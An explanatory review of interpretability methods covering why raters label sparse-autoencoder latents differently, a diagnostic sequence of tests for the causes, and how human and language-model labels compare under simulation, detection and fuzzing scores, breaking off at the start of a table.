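Comparing the labels' predictions instead of their wording still requires choosing a cut-off for a match. If "names of medicines" fits 40 new texts, "instructions for taking medicine" fits 25, and 20 texts fit both, the overlap is 20 of the 45 texts that fit at least one label, or 44%. The labels would match with a cut-off of 40% but not 50%.

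A paper could truthfully report any of the three uncorrected rates, and a reader who saw only "75% of labels matched" would think much better of the raters than one who saw 10%. Requiring labels to share only a subject, rather than a meaning, nearly doubles the uncorrected rate, but almost all of the gain disappears after the correction because labels for different medical latents also match under the looser rule.

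## What does disagreement reveal about a latent?

When one rater labels a latent "names of medicines" and another labels it "instructions for taking medicine", the mismatch may come from the latent, the texts they read or the raters themselves. The mismatch looks the same in all three cases, so finding the cause takes further tests.

### The latent has several meanings

If a latent responds to two unrelated things, each rater may notice a different one and write a label that is correct but incomplete. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for describing such units. It collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations and sorts them into five groups by content. A language model then describes each group from its 20 strongest texts.

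OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM's descriptions of it include numbers and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. Two people who each read a handful of texts could easily arrive at different descriptions from that list.

PRISM produces five descriptions even for a unit with one meaning, so the number of descriptions doesn't show how many meanings a unit has. It is more useful to test whether each description predicts activation. For each description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten matching texts, then measured how often the unit was more active on one of these than on a random text. Chance is 0.50. The last column below gives the average score of the remaining four descriptions, calculated from the other two columns as (5 × average − best)/4.

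| Units | Best of five descriptions | Average of all five | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 XL neurons, with descriptions borrowed from other neurons | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 Small latents | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 latents | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

For GPT-2 XL neurons, the other four descriptions do better than borrowed ones, so many of these neurons probably respond to more than one thing. For latents, the other four do no better than chance, so there is no sign of extra meanings. But the scoring may not suit latents. It averages activation over a long text, so a latent that fires on one word barely raises the average. The published formula also gives no credit when the latent fires on neither text.

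In the human part of the study, one co-author labelled the five groups of texts for each of six units without seeing the model's descriptions. For a neuron with mixed content, the person and the model both mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but only the person wrote "separation" and "encryption", and only the model wrote "recollection" and "personal experiences". The person also rated how coherent each unit was. Kopf and colleagues report that these ratings correlated highly with PRISM's automated measure, but they don't give the figure. Because only one person took part, the study can't show how often people agree. This kind of disagreement would arise when someone overlooks a meaning, and the person had little chance to do that because the texts were already sorted into groups.

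When raters label a latent differently, a researcher can test whether it has several meanings by writing new texts that fit each label and others that fit only what the labels might have in common. Suppose one rater writes "chess openings" and another writes "recipes". If new chess and recipe texts both activate the latent but instructions for assembling a wardrobe don't, the latent probably has two meanings. If the wardrobe instructions activate it too, each rater saw part of a single pattern, perhaps sequences of steps.

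### The raters read different parts of the activation range

Jermyn scored each band of activation separately, and his interpretations fitted the higher bands better than the lower ones. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have learned a direction slightly different from the one it should have, which would make a latent behave inconsistently at low activations. They also think some latents may be polysemantic at low activations. In either case, a rater who reads only the texts that activate a latent most strongly and one who reads texts from the whole range can reach different labels without misreading anything.

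Their DNA latent is a mild case. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA sequences. But the latent can also fire on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", which comes just before a DNA sequence but isn't DNA itself. A rater who saw several examples like this might write "DNA and the notation that introduces it".

PRISM gives a rough idea of how much harder the weak examples are. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of five descriptions scored 0.85 when the texts came from the top quarter of activations and 0.69 when they came from the bottom quarter. Borrowed descriptions scored 0.65, so the weakest texts gave the model little useful information.

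The exact cutoff for a "strong" example can matter too. Zhou and colleagues argue that a fixed threshold mostly selects examples that only just pass it. Changing the threshold slightly can then replace many of these examples and make a latent appear to mean something else. They show this instability in a simulation, not with human raters.

A researcher can check for this cause by sorting the activating texts by strength and marking which ones each label fits. If one label fits the strong texts and the other fits the weak ones, both raters should see the full range and label the latent again. If their new labels agree, the original selection of texts probably caused the disagreement. If the labels still differ, a clear pattern specific to the weak texts suggests a second meaning, while a random-looking mixture suggests noise.

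### The raters chose different breadths

Two raters can see the same pattern but disagree about what it includes. An example in *From Input to Output* is latent 6750 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B. DAFI's first description mixed words for "added" with words related to supplements. After five rounds of revision, DAFI narrowed it to words for adding, such as "added", "append" and "bolt on", and excluded "extra" and "supplementary". A person might reasonably have stopped at either description.

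DAFI tests the edge with two measures. *Act* is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the latent, and *Bnd* is the share of near misses on which it stays silent. The input score is their harmonic mean:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{2 \cdot Act \cdot Bnd}{Act + Bnd}$$

The two parts of the score are more informative than the total. If half the texts that fit a label activate the latent and none of the near misses do, *Act* is 0.5, *Bnd* is 1 and the score is 0.67. In that case, the label is probably too broad. If every text that fits the label activates the latent but half the near misses do too, the score is again 0.67, but the label is probably too narrow.

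Some disputes about breadth come from the size of the dictionary. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting as a broad latent in a small SAE corresponding to several narrower latents in a larger SAE that overlap little with each other. In the smallest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, one latent responds to "the" in mathematical writing. Larger dictionaries have separate latents for "the" in subjects such as machine learning, where the latent promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and abstract algebra, where it promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". A rater who saw the broad latent mostly in algebra examples could reasonably label it "'the' in algebra".

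The same paper describes feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some examples of it. In a hypothetical case, a latent for countries does not activate on "France" because another latent covers France. The label "countries" is then slightly wrong, but a rater would have little reason to write "countries except France" without happening to test "France".

When one label is broader than the other, texts that fit only the broad one can show which is better. The broad label is better if these texts activate the latent, and the narrow one is better if they don't. If only some do, that suggests absorption or a boundary that neither rater found. When the latent has two unrelated meanings, each label fits some texts that the other doesn't.

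The broad label has a drawback even when it is accurate, because it is more likely to fit other latents too. For example, McCann found the label "plural nouns" on 101 latents.

### One rater described the trigger and the other the effect

*From Input to Output* explains this cause with a latent that is active on "cat" and "kitten". Amplifying it makes the model more likely to produce "cute" and "lovely". One rater could call it a latent for cats and another a latent for affectionate words, and each would be right about half of what it does. A full description would be that the latent pushes the model towards affectionate language when the text is about cats.

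DAFI found the structure illustrated by the cat latent in most of the latents it examined. Of 250 latents, 215 had descriptions that passed the tests at both ends. A language model compared each latent's two descriptions, and the researchers reviewed the results.

| Relation between trigger and effect | Share of the 215 latents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials; promotes "mortar" |
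| Different but connected concepts | 63.7% | Trucks; promotes "freight" and "loading" |
| No supported connection | 7.0% | The word "progress"; promotes "whilst" and "enquiry" |

The last two rows make up the 70.7% of latents whose descriptions were not equivalent. This figure doesn't measure how often people disagree, because two raters who both work only from the activating texts would never split in this way, however different the effects are. The comparison was also strict, and a shared topic wasn't enough for equivalence. Trucks and freight counted as different, although two people might both have written "trucking". Even the two researchers who sorted a sample by hand often chose different categories.

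Looking at effects can also make a latent with puzzling triggers look simple. The latent for "the" in mathematical writing sometimes fires on "special" and "this". Bricken and colleagues interpret it as predicting a mathematical noun, which can come right after any of the three words. A rater who ignores the output words might call the latent polysemantic.

This cause is easy to check by asking each rater for two descriptions, one of what activates the latent and one of what it promotes. If the raters agree on both, their original labels never conflicted. If they disagree only about what the latent promotes, researchers can amplify it and see which words become more likely. DAFI scores a description by adding credit for the promoted words it covers and subtracting a penalty for the suppressed words it covers. "Affectionate words" would score well for the cat latent, while "words describing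 animals" would lose points if the latent suppressed "fierce".

A proposal posted on an online forum in 2026 would sort latents before anyone labels them. Input latents have a shared pattern in the words up to the strongest activation, output latents have one in the words that follow, and cross latents need both. Obscure latents seem to have no shared pattern. The sorting would depend on the similarity between short pieces of text, averaged over all pairs of examples. Its author had not yet tested it, and averaging could misclassify a latent with two clear meanings. If each meaning has five examples, and similarity is 0.8 within a meaning and 0.1 between them, the average over the 45 pairs is 0.41, so the latent could be classed as obscure even though both meanings are easy to label.

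### The evidence hid the pattern

Latent 1830 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B had 45 activating examples on Neuronpedia, most of them dominated by the word "the". A rater would probably have mentioned "the" in their description, and two raters might have disagreed about which uses of the word the latent represented.

DAFI instead tested the model's vocabulary directly, placing each of 255,994 tokens, one at a time, after the marker that opens a text. The latent responded to 22 of them, none of which appeared in the 45 examples. It responded most strongly to "InThe", with an activation of 40.25, followed by "inthe" at 29.00. The Italian words "Nei", "Nella" and "Nel", which all mean "in the", came next among the examples that *From Input to Output* lists. The latent also responded to related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. The pattern was "in the" across languages, which careful reading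 of the original examples might never have revealed.

DAFI's most specific description of this latent scored a perfect 1.0 on both *Act* and *Bnd*. It described the Italian words accurately but mentioned nothing else, leaving out the two strongest tokens. Tests built from a label can show that its predictions are right without showing how much of the latent it misses. When two raters disagree, each label therefore needs testing on texts that fit the other label and on a fresh sample of the latent's activations.

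A single word is sometimes too little context to activate a latent. For latent 3450 in the same layer, none of the 255,994 tokens activated it alone, but 39 did with "Despite" in front, including "soundness" and "flawless". A rater who tested a correct interpretation by typing only "flawless" into a dashboard would see no activation and might abandon the interpretation.

The choice of dataset can completely change what a latent or neuron appears to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activate neurons in BERT, an older Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about what songs mean. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.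 Each set looked consistent, so a rater who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt their label.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace part of this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences sit close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along any direction in one dataset may therefore come from the same small cluster and resemble one another, even if the direction is unrelated to what they share. The study covered neurons and random directions, and latents may behave differently. However, when Zhou and colleagues collected descriptions of image latents, how much the descriptions varied also depended on the pictures shown.

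To detect this cause, interpreters need a new kind of evidence, because more examples from the same source may have the same gap. Direct probing is practical for a few disputed latents. The model processes about 0.59 million token positions on average to probe one latent, compared with 4.72 million for the text collection behind Neuronpedia's examples. For 100 latents, direct probing used more compute. It also gave slightly worse descriptions overall, with a final input score of 88.5% against 91.4% for descriptions that started from Neuronpedia's examples, so it works better as a supplement than as a replacement.

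### The raters differ, and the latent is not at fault

People vary in how readily they see patterns. In the BERT study, six annotators recorded between about 0.6 and 1.6 patterns per direction. They didn't all judge the same directions, so some of the variation may come from what they were shown, but Bolukbasi and colleagues suspect that some patterns came from an annotator's overactive imagination.

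Raters can also disagree because they have different knowledge. One base64 latent puzzled Bricken and colleagues, and the first clue was its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is six spaces in base64. A programmer might recognise the string, while someone who had never heard of base64 could study the examples for an hour without identifying the pattern. Their disagreement would reflect what each rater knows and reveal almost nothing about the latent.

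If one rater knew more or was more careful, that rater's label should predict activation on new texts and the other label should fail, whereas both labels work when the latent has two meanings. A difference in knowledge or care can look like a confusion between trigger and effect, since a label for the effect may also fail on new texts, so it makes sense to check the two boxes first.

### A diagnostic order

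The order of the tests matters because some results are hard to interpret without the earlier ones. For example, comparing the quality of two labels is of little use if the interpreters who wrote them would label the same latent differently a week later.

The first step is to have each rater repeat the task a few weeks later, without seeing their old labels and with some undisputed latents mixed in. If a rater's labels change on both kinds of latent, the rater is unreliable and the original disagreement is weak evidence about the latent. If the labels change only on disputed latents, those latents or their examples are probably ambiguous. If both raters keep their different labels, the disagreement is stable and worth investigating.

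The next step is to show both raters more evidence, still without letting them see each other's answers. Adding it in stages helps identify why they disagree. The first stage shows the full activation range, the second adds the output words and the second box, and the last adds another dataset and direct probing. If the labels converge after a stage, the raters probably disagreed because they lacked the evidence added at that stage. If one rater adopts the other's label only after a specialist explains the examples, the disagreement came from a gap in that rater's knowledge.

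If the interpreters still disagree, they can test both labels on new texts. These should include texts that fit both labels, texts that fit only one, and texts that are close to both but fit neither. A dash in the table means that no text fits label B without also fitting label A.

| Fits both | Only A | Only B | Close to both | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Silent | Silent | Silent | The latent responds to the overlap, and both labels are too broad |
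| Active | Active | Active | Silent | Two meanings, or one pattern that the labels divide between them |
| Active | Active | Active | Active | One pattern, wider than either label |
| Active | Active | – | Silent | A has the right breadth and B is too narrow |
| Active | Silent | – | Silent | B has the right breadth and A is too broad |
| Active | Active | Silent | Silent | A is right, and B's author misread the evidence or described the effect |
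| Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Neither label works, so the evidence may have misled both raters |

The medicine labels could fall in the first row. If the latent activates on "Take 200 mg of ibuprofen twice a day" but not on a list of painkillers or on "Take two tablets after meals", it activates only when a drug name appears inside an instruction. Each rater described one of those two conditions.

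Real results won't divide cleanly into "active" and "silent", so a study should report the share of texts in each group that activate the latent. Few texts may fit both labels if A or B is very narrow, and the first column will be empty if the labels are unrelated.

The last test is to count how many activating texts fit at least one of the two labels, using a fresh sample from the whole activation range. If label A fits 45% of them, label B fits 40%, and 5% fit both, the two labels together cover 45 + 40 − 5, or 80%, much more than either alone. If the new-input test also found that texts fitting either label activate the latent and texts between them don't, two meanings are the best explanation, and the latent should keep both labels. If the two labels together covered only 48%, B would add almost nothing to A. If another pair of labels covers only 30% in total, most of the latent is still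 unexplained, and it may have further meanings or no describable pattern.

A union of labels covers at least as much as each label alone, so some improvement is expected. In PRISM, borrowed descriptions averaged 0.52 but the best of five reached 0.65, which shows how much extra descriptions can raise a score. A fair comparison would therefore join label A to labels borrowed from other latents and measure how much coverage they add. It should also count the texts that fit the union without activating the latent, because a long enough list of topics would cover everything.

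### How well does disagreement predict ambiguity?

The most direct evidence comes from the BERT study, in which two annotators judged whether each set of ten sentences had a pattern. They didn't know whether a set held the top sentences for a neuron or direction, or a random selection. Bolukbasi and colleagues don't report kappa, but we can estimate it from the counts if we assume the split verdicts divide evenly between the annotators.

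| Where the sentences came from | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators split | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for neurons | 20 | 3 | 2 (8%) | 0.70 |
| Top sentences for random directions | 27 | 0 | 6 (18%) | −0.10 |
| Random sentences | 4 | 14 | 11 (38%) | 0.14 |

Annotators disagreed far more often about random sentences than about a neuron's top sentences. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur only about 1% of the time, so disagreement seems to rise when a set of texts has no strong pattern. The difference in disagreement between neurons and random directions could easily be due to chance. The study measured only whether people saw a pattern, not whether they named the same one.

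Disagreement between annotators can be a poor guide to whether a neuron has several meanings. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across their four datasets, yet annotators rarely split over whether a neuron's sentences had a pattern. Looking for split verdicts would have missed most neurons with several apparent meanings. The image-model study *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* also offers little support for using disagreement this way, since its five difficult visualisations had descriptions just as similar as those of the five easy ones.

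Disagreement about an SAE latent plausibly indicates that the latent has several meanings or that its labels fit poorly, but this is untested. No published study appears to have compared latents that people labelled differently with latents they labelled alike on either measure. Studies of people provide evidence that the material shown affects agreement, and weaker evidence that differences between annotators do. The evidence for the other causes (multiple meanings, activation range, breadth, and the difference between what activates a unit and what the unit does) comes mainly from how units behave, so we know that raters could disagree for these reasons but not how often they do. Researchers have used the tests in the diagnostic order separately, but nobody seems to have tried the whole sequence on disputed latents.

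## How do human labels compare with language-model labels when activations are simulated?

Simulation tests a label by having a language model use it to predict what the latent will do on new texts, which is slow work for a person. It can score labels written by people or by models, so researchers use it to compare the two. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, OpenAI, May 2023) introduced the method and applied it to neurons. The best later comparison of people with models is also about neurons.

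### From a label to a score

Simulation has three steps:

1. A person or a model, called the explainer, reads texts that activate the latent and writes a label.
2. A language model, called the simulator, reads the label and some new texts. Without seeing the real activations, it predicts one for every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The researcher calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all the tokens.

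$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})(a_t-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar{s})^2 \,\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}}$$

Here *s* is the predicted activation at token *t* and *a* is the real one. Their correlation, called the simulation score, is 1 if the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

Each prediction is usually an average of the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that the simulator assigns to each number (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*). If it assigns a probability of 70% to 10 and 30% to 0, the prediction is 7.

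Suppose a latent fires on "stop" after "don't" and slightly less strongly after "won't", but not on other uses of "stop". Three raters write different labels, and for each label a simulator predicts an activation of 10 where the label applies and 0 elsewhere.

| Word in the test text | Real activation | "the word stop" | "stop after don't" | "stop after don't or won't" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
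| "stop" after "won't" | 8 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| "stop" in "bus stop" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| "stop" in "stop sign" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| "table" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "green" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score on all six words** | | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| **Score without "bus stop" and "stop sign"** | | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

For the first label, the numerator is 60 and the two sums in the denominator are 133.3 and 110, so the score is 60/√(133.3 × 110), or 0.50. Simulation ranks the labels sensibly on all six words, but without the two other uses of "stop", the over-broad first label ties with the accurate third one. If two raters disagree about whether the latent responds to every "stop", simulation can resolve the disagreement only if the test text contains some of the other uses.

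EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used this latent in July 2024 to explain why simulation favours broad labels. Leo Gao, who worked on the OpenAI study, had already found a "don't stop" neuron and was the first on the team to notice that its machine-written labels were too broad. In the table, though, the bias comes from the choice of text rather than from the correlation itself. Adding back just one of the two other uses would cut the broad label's score from 0.99 to 0.66.

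Most studies choose text that rarely includes near misses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the researchers measured each latent on 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens. GPT-4 wrote a label from five of the 20 strongest fragments, and GPT-3.5 then simulated the latent on ten fragments, five strong and five random. The researchers would have preferred to use only random fragments, but most latents would never have fired strongly in such a small sample. Adding strong fragments fixes that, but near misses still appear only by chance. If one fragment in 200 contains another use of "stop", the chance that five random fragments include one is about 2.5%.

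### People against models, on neurons

In May 2023, OpenAI reported that people still wrote better labels for neurons than even GPT-4 did. Bills and colleagues had contractors write labels as a baseline, after researchers on the team had tried it on a smaller scale. OpenAI's summary of the work doesn't give the size of the gap between human and GPT-4 labels.

GPT-4's labels were a weak baseline. Their average score was 0.151, according to Choi and colleagues, and fewer than 1% of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored 0.8 or more. This was partly because the neurons themselves were hard to explain. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that Bills and colleagues adjusted combinations of neurons until they were easier to explain, and the average score reached 0.718, compared with 0.147 for ordinary neurons in the same layer. The gap between people and models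 on neurons may therefore be a poor guide to the gap on latents, which are supposed to be easier to explain.

The contractors also judged labels to check the scores, because a label could in principle score well by giving the simulator clues that mean nothing to a human reader. Atkinson and Feucht report that people preferred the higher-scoring labels, which is evidence against this possibility. They add that larger simulators did better but had not reached human performance.

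*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, October 2023) gives figures for both kinds of judgement. It compares five ways of showing a neuron's activity to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Five of the researchers rated the resulting labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced each one. All the rated neurons had scored above 0.35 in the OpenAI study, and the simulation scores below come from larger samples of such neurons.

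| What the prompt shows | GPT-3.5 labels: simulation | GPT-3.5 labels: human rating | GPT-4 labels: simulation | GPT-4 labels: human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token with its activation | 0.242 | 3.49 | 0.228 | 4.37 |
| Text and a list of strong tokens | 0.293 | 4.31 | 0.225 | 4.40 |
| Text with strong tokens in brackets | 0.260 | 4.05 | 0.224 | 4.27 |
| Brackets and list | 0.283 | 4.20 | 0.217 | 4.35 |
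| Brackets, list and activation values | 0.279 | 3.84 | 0.222 | 4.31 |

For GPT-3.5, people and simulation ranked the prompts in the same order, except that third and fourth place were swapped. For GPT-4, the prompts were too close to separate by either measure.

The two measures disagreed when the explainer changed. With the first prompt, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised the average human rating by 0.88 points, while the simulation score fell slightly. The simulator was a version of GPT-3.5, so it may have been unable to use the extra detail in GPT-4's labels. The raters also judged the two models' labels in separate comparisons and may have changed their standards in between. Still, the simulation score did not reflect a large improvement in five researchers' ratings, which raises concerns about using simulation to rank a person against a model.

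In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research group Transluce found that their automated labels scored higher than a human expert's on 100 random neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reversing the earlier result. They generated the labels with a version of GPT-4o-mini that they had trained on high-scoring labels.

| Simulator | Average score, expert | Average score, model | Neurons on which the model won |
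|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained for the task | 0.55 | 0.61 | 75 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted only | 0.34 | 0.38 | 65 of 100 |

Both differences are statistically significant (*p* = 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.02). The expert was one of the researchers. Four people first described several neurons, and the one whose labels consistently scored highest labelled the rest. The expert saw the same examples as the model, could check a label's score and revise it, and spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. The final scores came from fresh text.

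But the model wrote 25 labels per neuron and the expert wrote an average of 3.01, and Choi and colleagues kept the best label from each side. If the scores of a neuron's labels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 25 will beat the best of three by about 0.06 on average, even when the model and the expert are equally good at writing labels. This is as large as the gap they found. The real variation can be much greater. For one neuron they use as an illustration, five machine-written labels scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86.

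Extra attempts are easy to generate with a model, so it is fair to count them as an advantage when someone has to label 458,752 neurons. But the result doesn't show that the model understood a typical neuron better than the expert did. The main comparison also used only one expert, and another person's labels might have scored quite differently. Choi and colleagues could have measured this variation in their trial with four people, but they used the trial only to choose their annotator.

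### The thinner record on latents

There is no equally careful comparison for SAE latents. The earliest relevant result concerns similar units, from a sparse dictionary trained on the language model BERT. Researchers tested them with SASC, a 2023 method that Atkinson and Feucht describe. A helper model writes a label, then writes new texts to match it. The score is how many standard deviations more active the unit is on these texts than on ordinary ones. Labels from GPT-3 scored higher than human labels. However, the same helper wrote both the GPT-3 labels and the test texts, so it could have been better at writing suitable examples for its own labels than for human ones.

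In July 2024, EleutherAI compared human and language-model labels for actual latents, taken from a GPT-2 SAE with about 132,000 latents. One person, Gonçalo Paulo, labelled 35 latents, while language models labelled 350. EleutherAI concluded that the models' explanations were similar to the human ones. It scored the explanations by detection and fuzzing, two yes-or-no tests that replace the simulation of activations, although the result is often misremembered as a simulation result.

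The comparison used only 35 latents, so its "similar" result could easily hide a modest advantage for either human or model labels. In later work with latents from Gemma 2 9B, the middle half of fuzzing scores ran from 0.67 to 0.86, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.14. If Paulo's scores varied as much, his average would have a margin of error of about ±0.05. EleutherAI also warned that people don't always write labels to maximise these scores, and that a label people find good might need a different score.

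In the 2025 version of this research, Paulo and colleagues again found that labels from Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as a human's. Claude's labels were not much better than Llama's, but the researchers had tuned their prompts for Llama.

Models and people can disagree about latents even when nobody has to write a label. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (January 2026), a study of using latents to steer models, three psychologists judged whether each of 723 candidate latents was valid and then discussed their disagreements. They accepted 138. The language model Qwen3-235B-Thinking accepted 286, including 103 of the psychologists' 138. The paper emphasises that the model found 75% of the latents the psychologists accepted, but the psychologists rejected 64% of the latents the model accepted. The full counts give a kappa of about 0.31 between the model and the panel.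 These results suggest that the model was much more lenient, though they compare it with a group verdict and did not test simulation.

No published study appears to have used simulation to compare human labels with those of a leading 2026 model. The explainers in the comparisons above date from 2024 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since then. Current models probably write higher-scoring labels than the expert in Choi and colleagues' study, whose labels already scored lower than a model's. It is not known how much higher the newer labels would score, or whether people would find them more accurate.

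### High scores for inaccurate labels

A label can earn a high simulation score and still be wrong about much of what a unit does. Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (September 2023) on 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in the OpenAI study. They had a language model write sentences containing words that fitted each label, then checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them.

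Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the examples that fitted a label did not activate the neuron. Recall was 0.50, meaning the labels missed half of the activating examples. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

Their explanation of how such labels get high scores is the "stop" problem in general form. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". If a share *p* of the excerpts in a text collection mention 2001, the chance that five random excerpts include at least one is

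$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

With one excerpt in 1,000, that is 0.5%. The label would almost always get a perfect score, but half of its predictions would be wrong in a test that represented the two years equally.

Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.1 between the simulation score and their own measure, which combines precision and recall. Simulation scores may still be useful, because the test covered only labels with scores between 0.8 and 1, and so narrow a range weakens any correlation. They also counted any activation above zero, which is strict for neurons, since many are slightly active on text that has little to do with their main role. The low precision is harder to explain this way, because a neuron that is supposed to respond to days of the week should respond to "Thursday".

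Latents can also fail to fire on text that seems to suit them. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), a language model wrote new texts to match latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Annotators then compared some of the texts that had failed to activate a latent with some that had succeeded, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the 62 failures "indistinguishable" from the latent's known examples, against 83% of the texts that did activate it. These ratings don't show how often latents fail, because the 62 texts were selected as failures, but they do show that a person can correctly apply a sensible idea of a latent and still make the wrong prediction. A low score would then reflect gaps in the latent rather than a mistake by the rater.

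Simulation scores can also be positive for latents that should have little to explain. In *Jumping Ahead* (July 2024), which compared JumpReLU SAEs with other kinds, Gemini Flash both labelled and simulated 1,000 latents from each SAE. A random SAE, included as a baseline, scored much worse than the trained ones, but its average was clearly above zero. One plausible reason is that even a random direction is more active on some words than on others, so a label that mentions those words will predict part of the pattern.

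So a human label with a score of 0.3 hasn't necessarily captured anything that the SAE learned. The useful comparison is with a baseline. Paulo and colleagues provide one for the yes-or-no tests, on which guessing gives about 0.50. The median detection score was 0.74 for a trained SAE, 0.54 for a randomly initialised one, and 0.51 for labels borrowed at random. On this measure, nearly all of the trained SAE's margin over chance disappears without training. (SAEs trained on random networks raise a separate problem.)

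### Asking for a yes or a no

Detection scoring is the best-known reply to these objections. A language model reads a label and five texts, then decides which texts activate the latent. It doesn't have to identify the token responsible or estimate the activation's strength. Paulo and colleagues argue that this is the right test because latents are inactive nearly all the time and a label should mainly separate active texts from inactive ones. For each latent, they used 100 activating texts, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 non-activating texts.

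Detection avoids some of simulation's faults. It tests weak activations as well as strong ones, and gives texts that don't activate the latent as much weight as texts that do. It is also much cheaper. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents would cost $588 by detection, $3,600 by the cheapest form of simulation, and $18,700 by simulation that predicts activations one token at a time.

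But it doesn't solve the "stop" problem. Suppose each of the six words in the earlier example comes from its own text. The usual score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active texts and the share of silent texts that the label classifies correctly.

| Test texts | "the word stop" | "stop after don't" | "stop after don't or won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
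| Without "bus stop" and "stop sign" | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

If the silent texts are all about something else, as randomly chosen ones usually are, detection can't tell the first label from the third any better than simulation could. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that many existing labels aren't specific enough to distinguish a latent from its closest neighbours. They suggest taking the silent texts from similar latents. The near misses in DAFI and McCann's discrimination scoring use the same idea. Another remedy would be to deliberately sample informative texts and then correct for the skew, as *Beyond Top Activations* did with images.

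Fuzzing is a closer substitute for simulation than detection is. In fuzzing, the judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. Paulo and colleagues scored 800 labels in several ways and found a rank correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation, but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. The choice of test could therefore easily change which of two people's labels scores higher.

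In one of their examples, a label describing web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. The simulation score was low because the simulator had to work out which pieces of each address would activate the latent, and the label doesn't include that information. In fuzzing, the judge only had to distinguish marked pieces of web addresses from marked words elsewhere. If one rater wrote "web addresses with parameters" and another named the exact character that activates the latent, their labels might score equally on fuzzing, but the second might score much higher on simulation.

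Paulo and colleagues tested which score comes closest to human opinion by having people rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 machine-written labels fitted about 700 texts. Fuzzing had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. With only 81 labels, the 95% interval for simulation runs from roughly 0.44 to 0.72, so the order of the three could be due to chance. All three scores reflect human judgement fairly well on average, but none is accurate enough to decide between two particular labels.

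All of them score one type of label too low. EleutherAI describes a latent that is active on assorted function words and punctuation but makes the model more likely to produce "she" and "her". The accurate label is that it promotes gendered pronouns. A simulator given this label has to guess where the original model would be about to write such a pronoun, which is much harder than spotting a word. People who pay attention to a latent's output words will write more labels of this kind, and their simulation scores will be lower as a result.

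In intervention scoring, Paulo and colleagues artificially activate a latent, let the model write, and measure how much more easily a second model can guess the label from the text. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test, as one would expect if some of them mainly affect the model's output.

### How much of a score belongs to the latent?

Scores also depend on decisions unrelated to who wrote the label. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (July 2026), van der Ben, Roch and colleagues measured this on roughly 250 latents from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one thing at a time: the collection of texts, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the label, or the label's wording. They also compared different SAEs. The intraclass correlation measures how consistent the same latents' scores were after each change.

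| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
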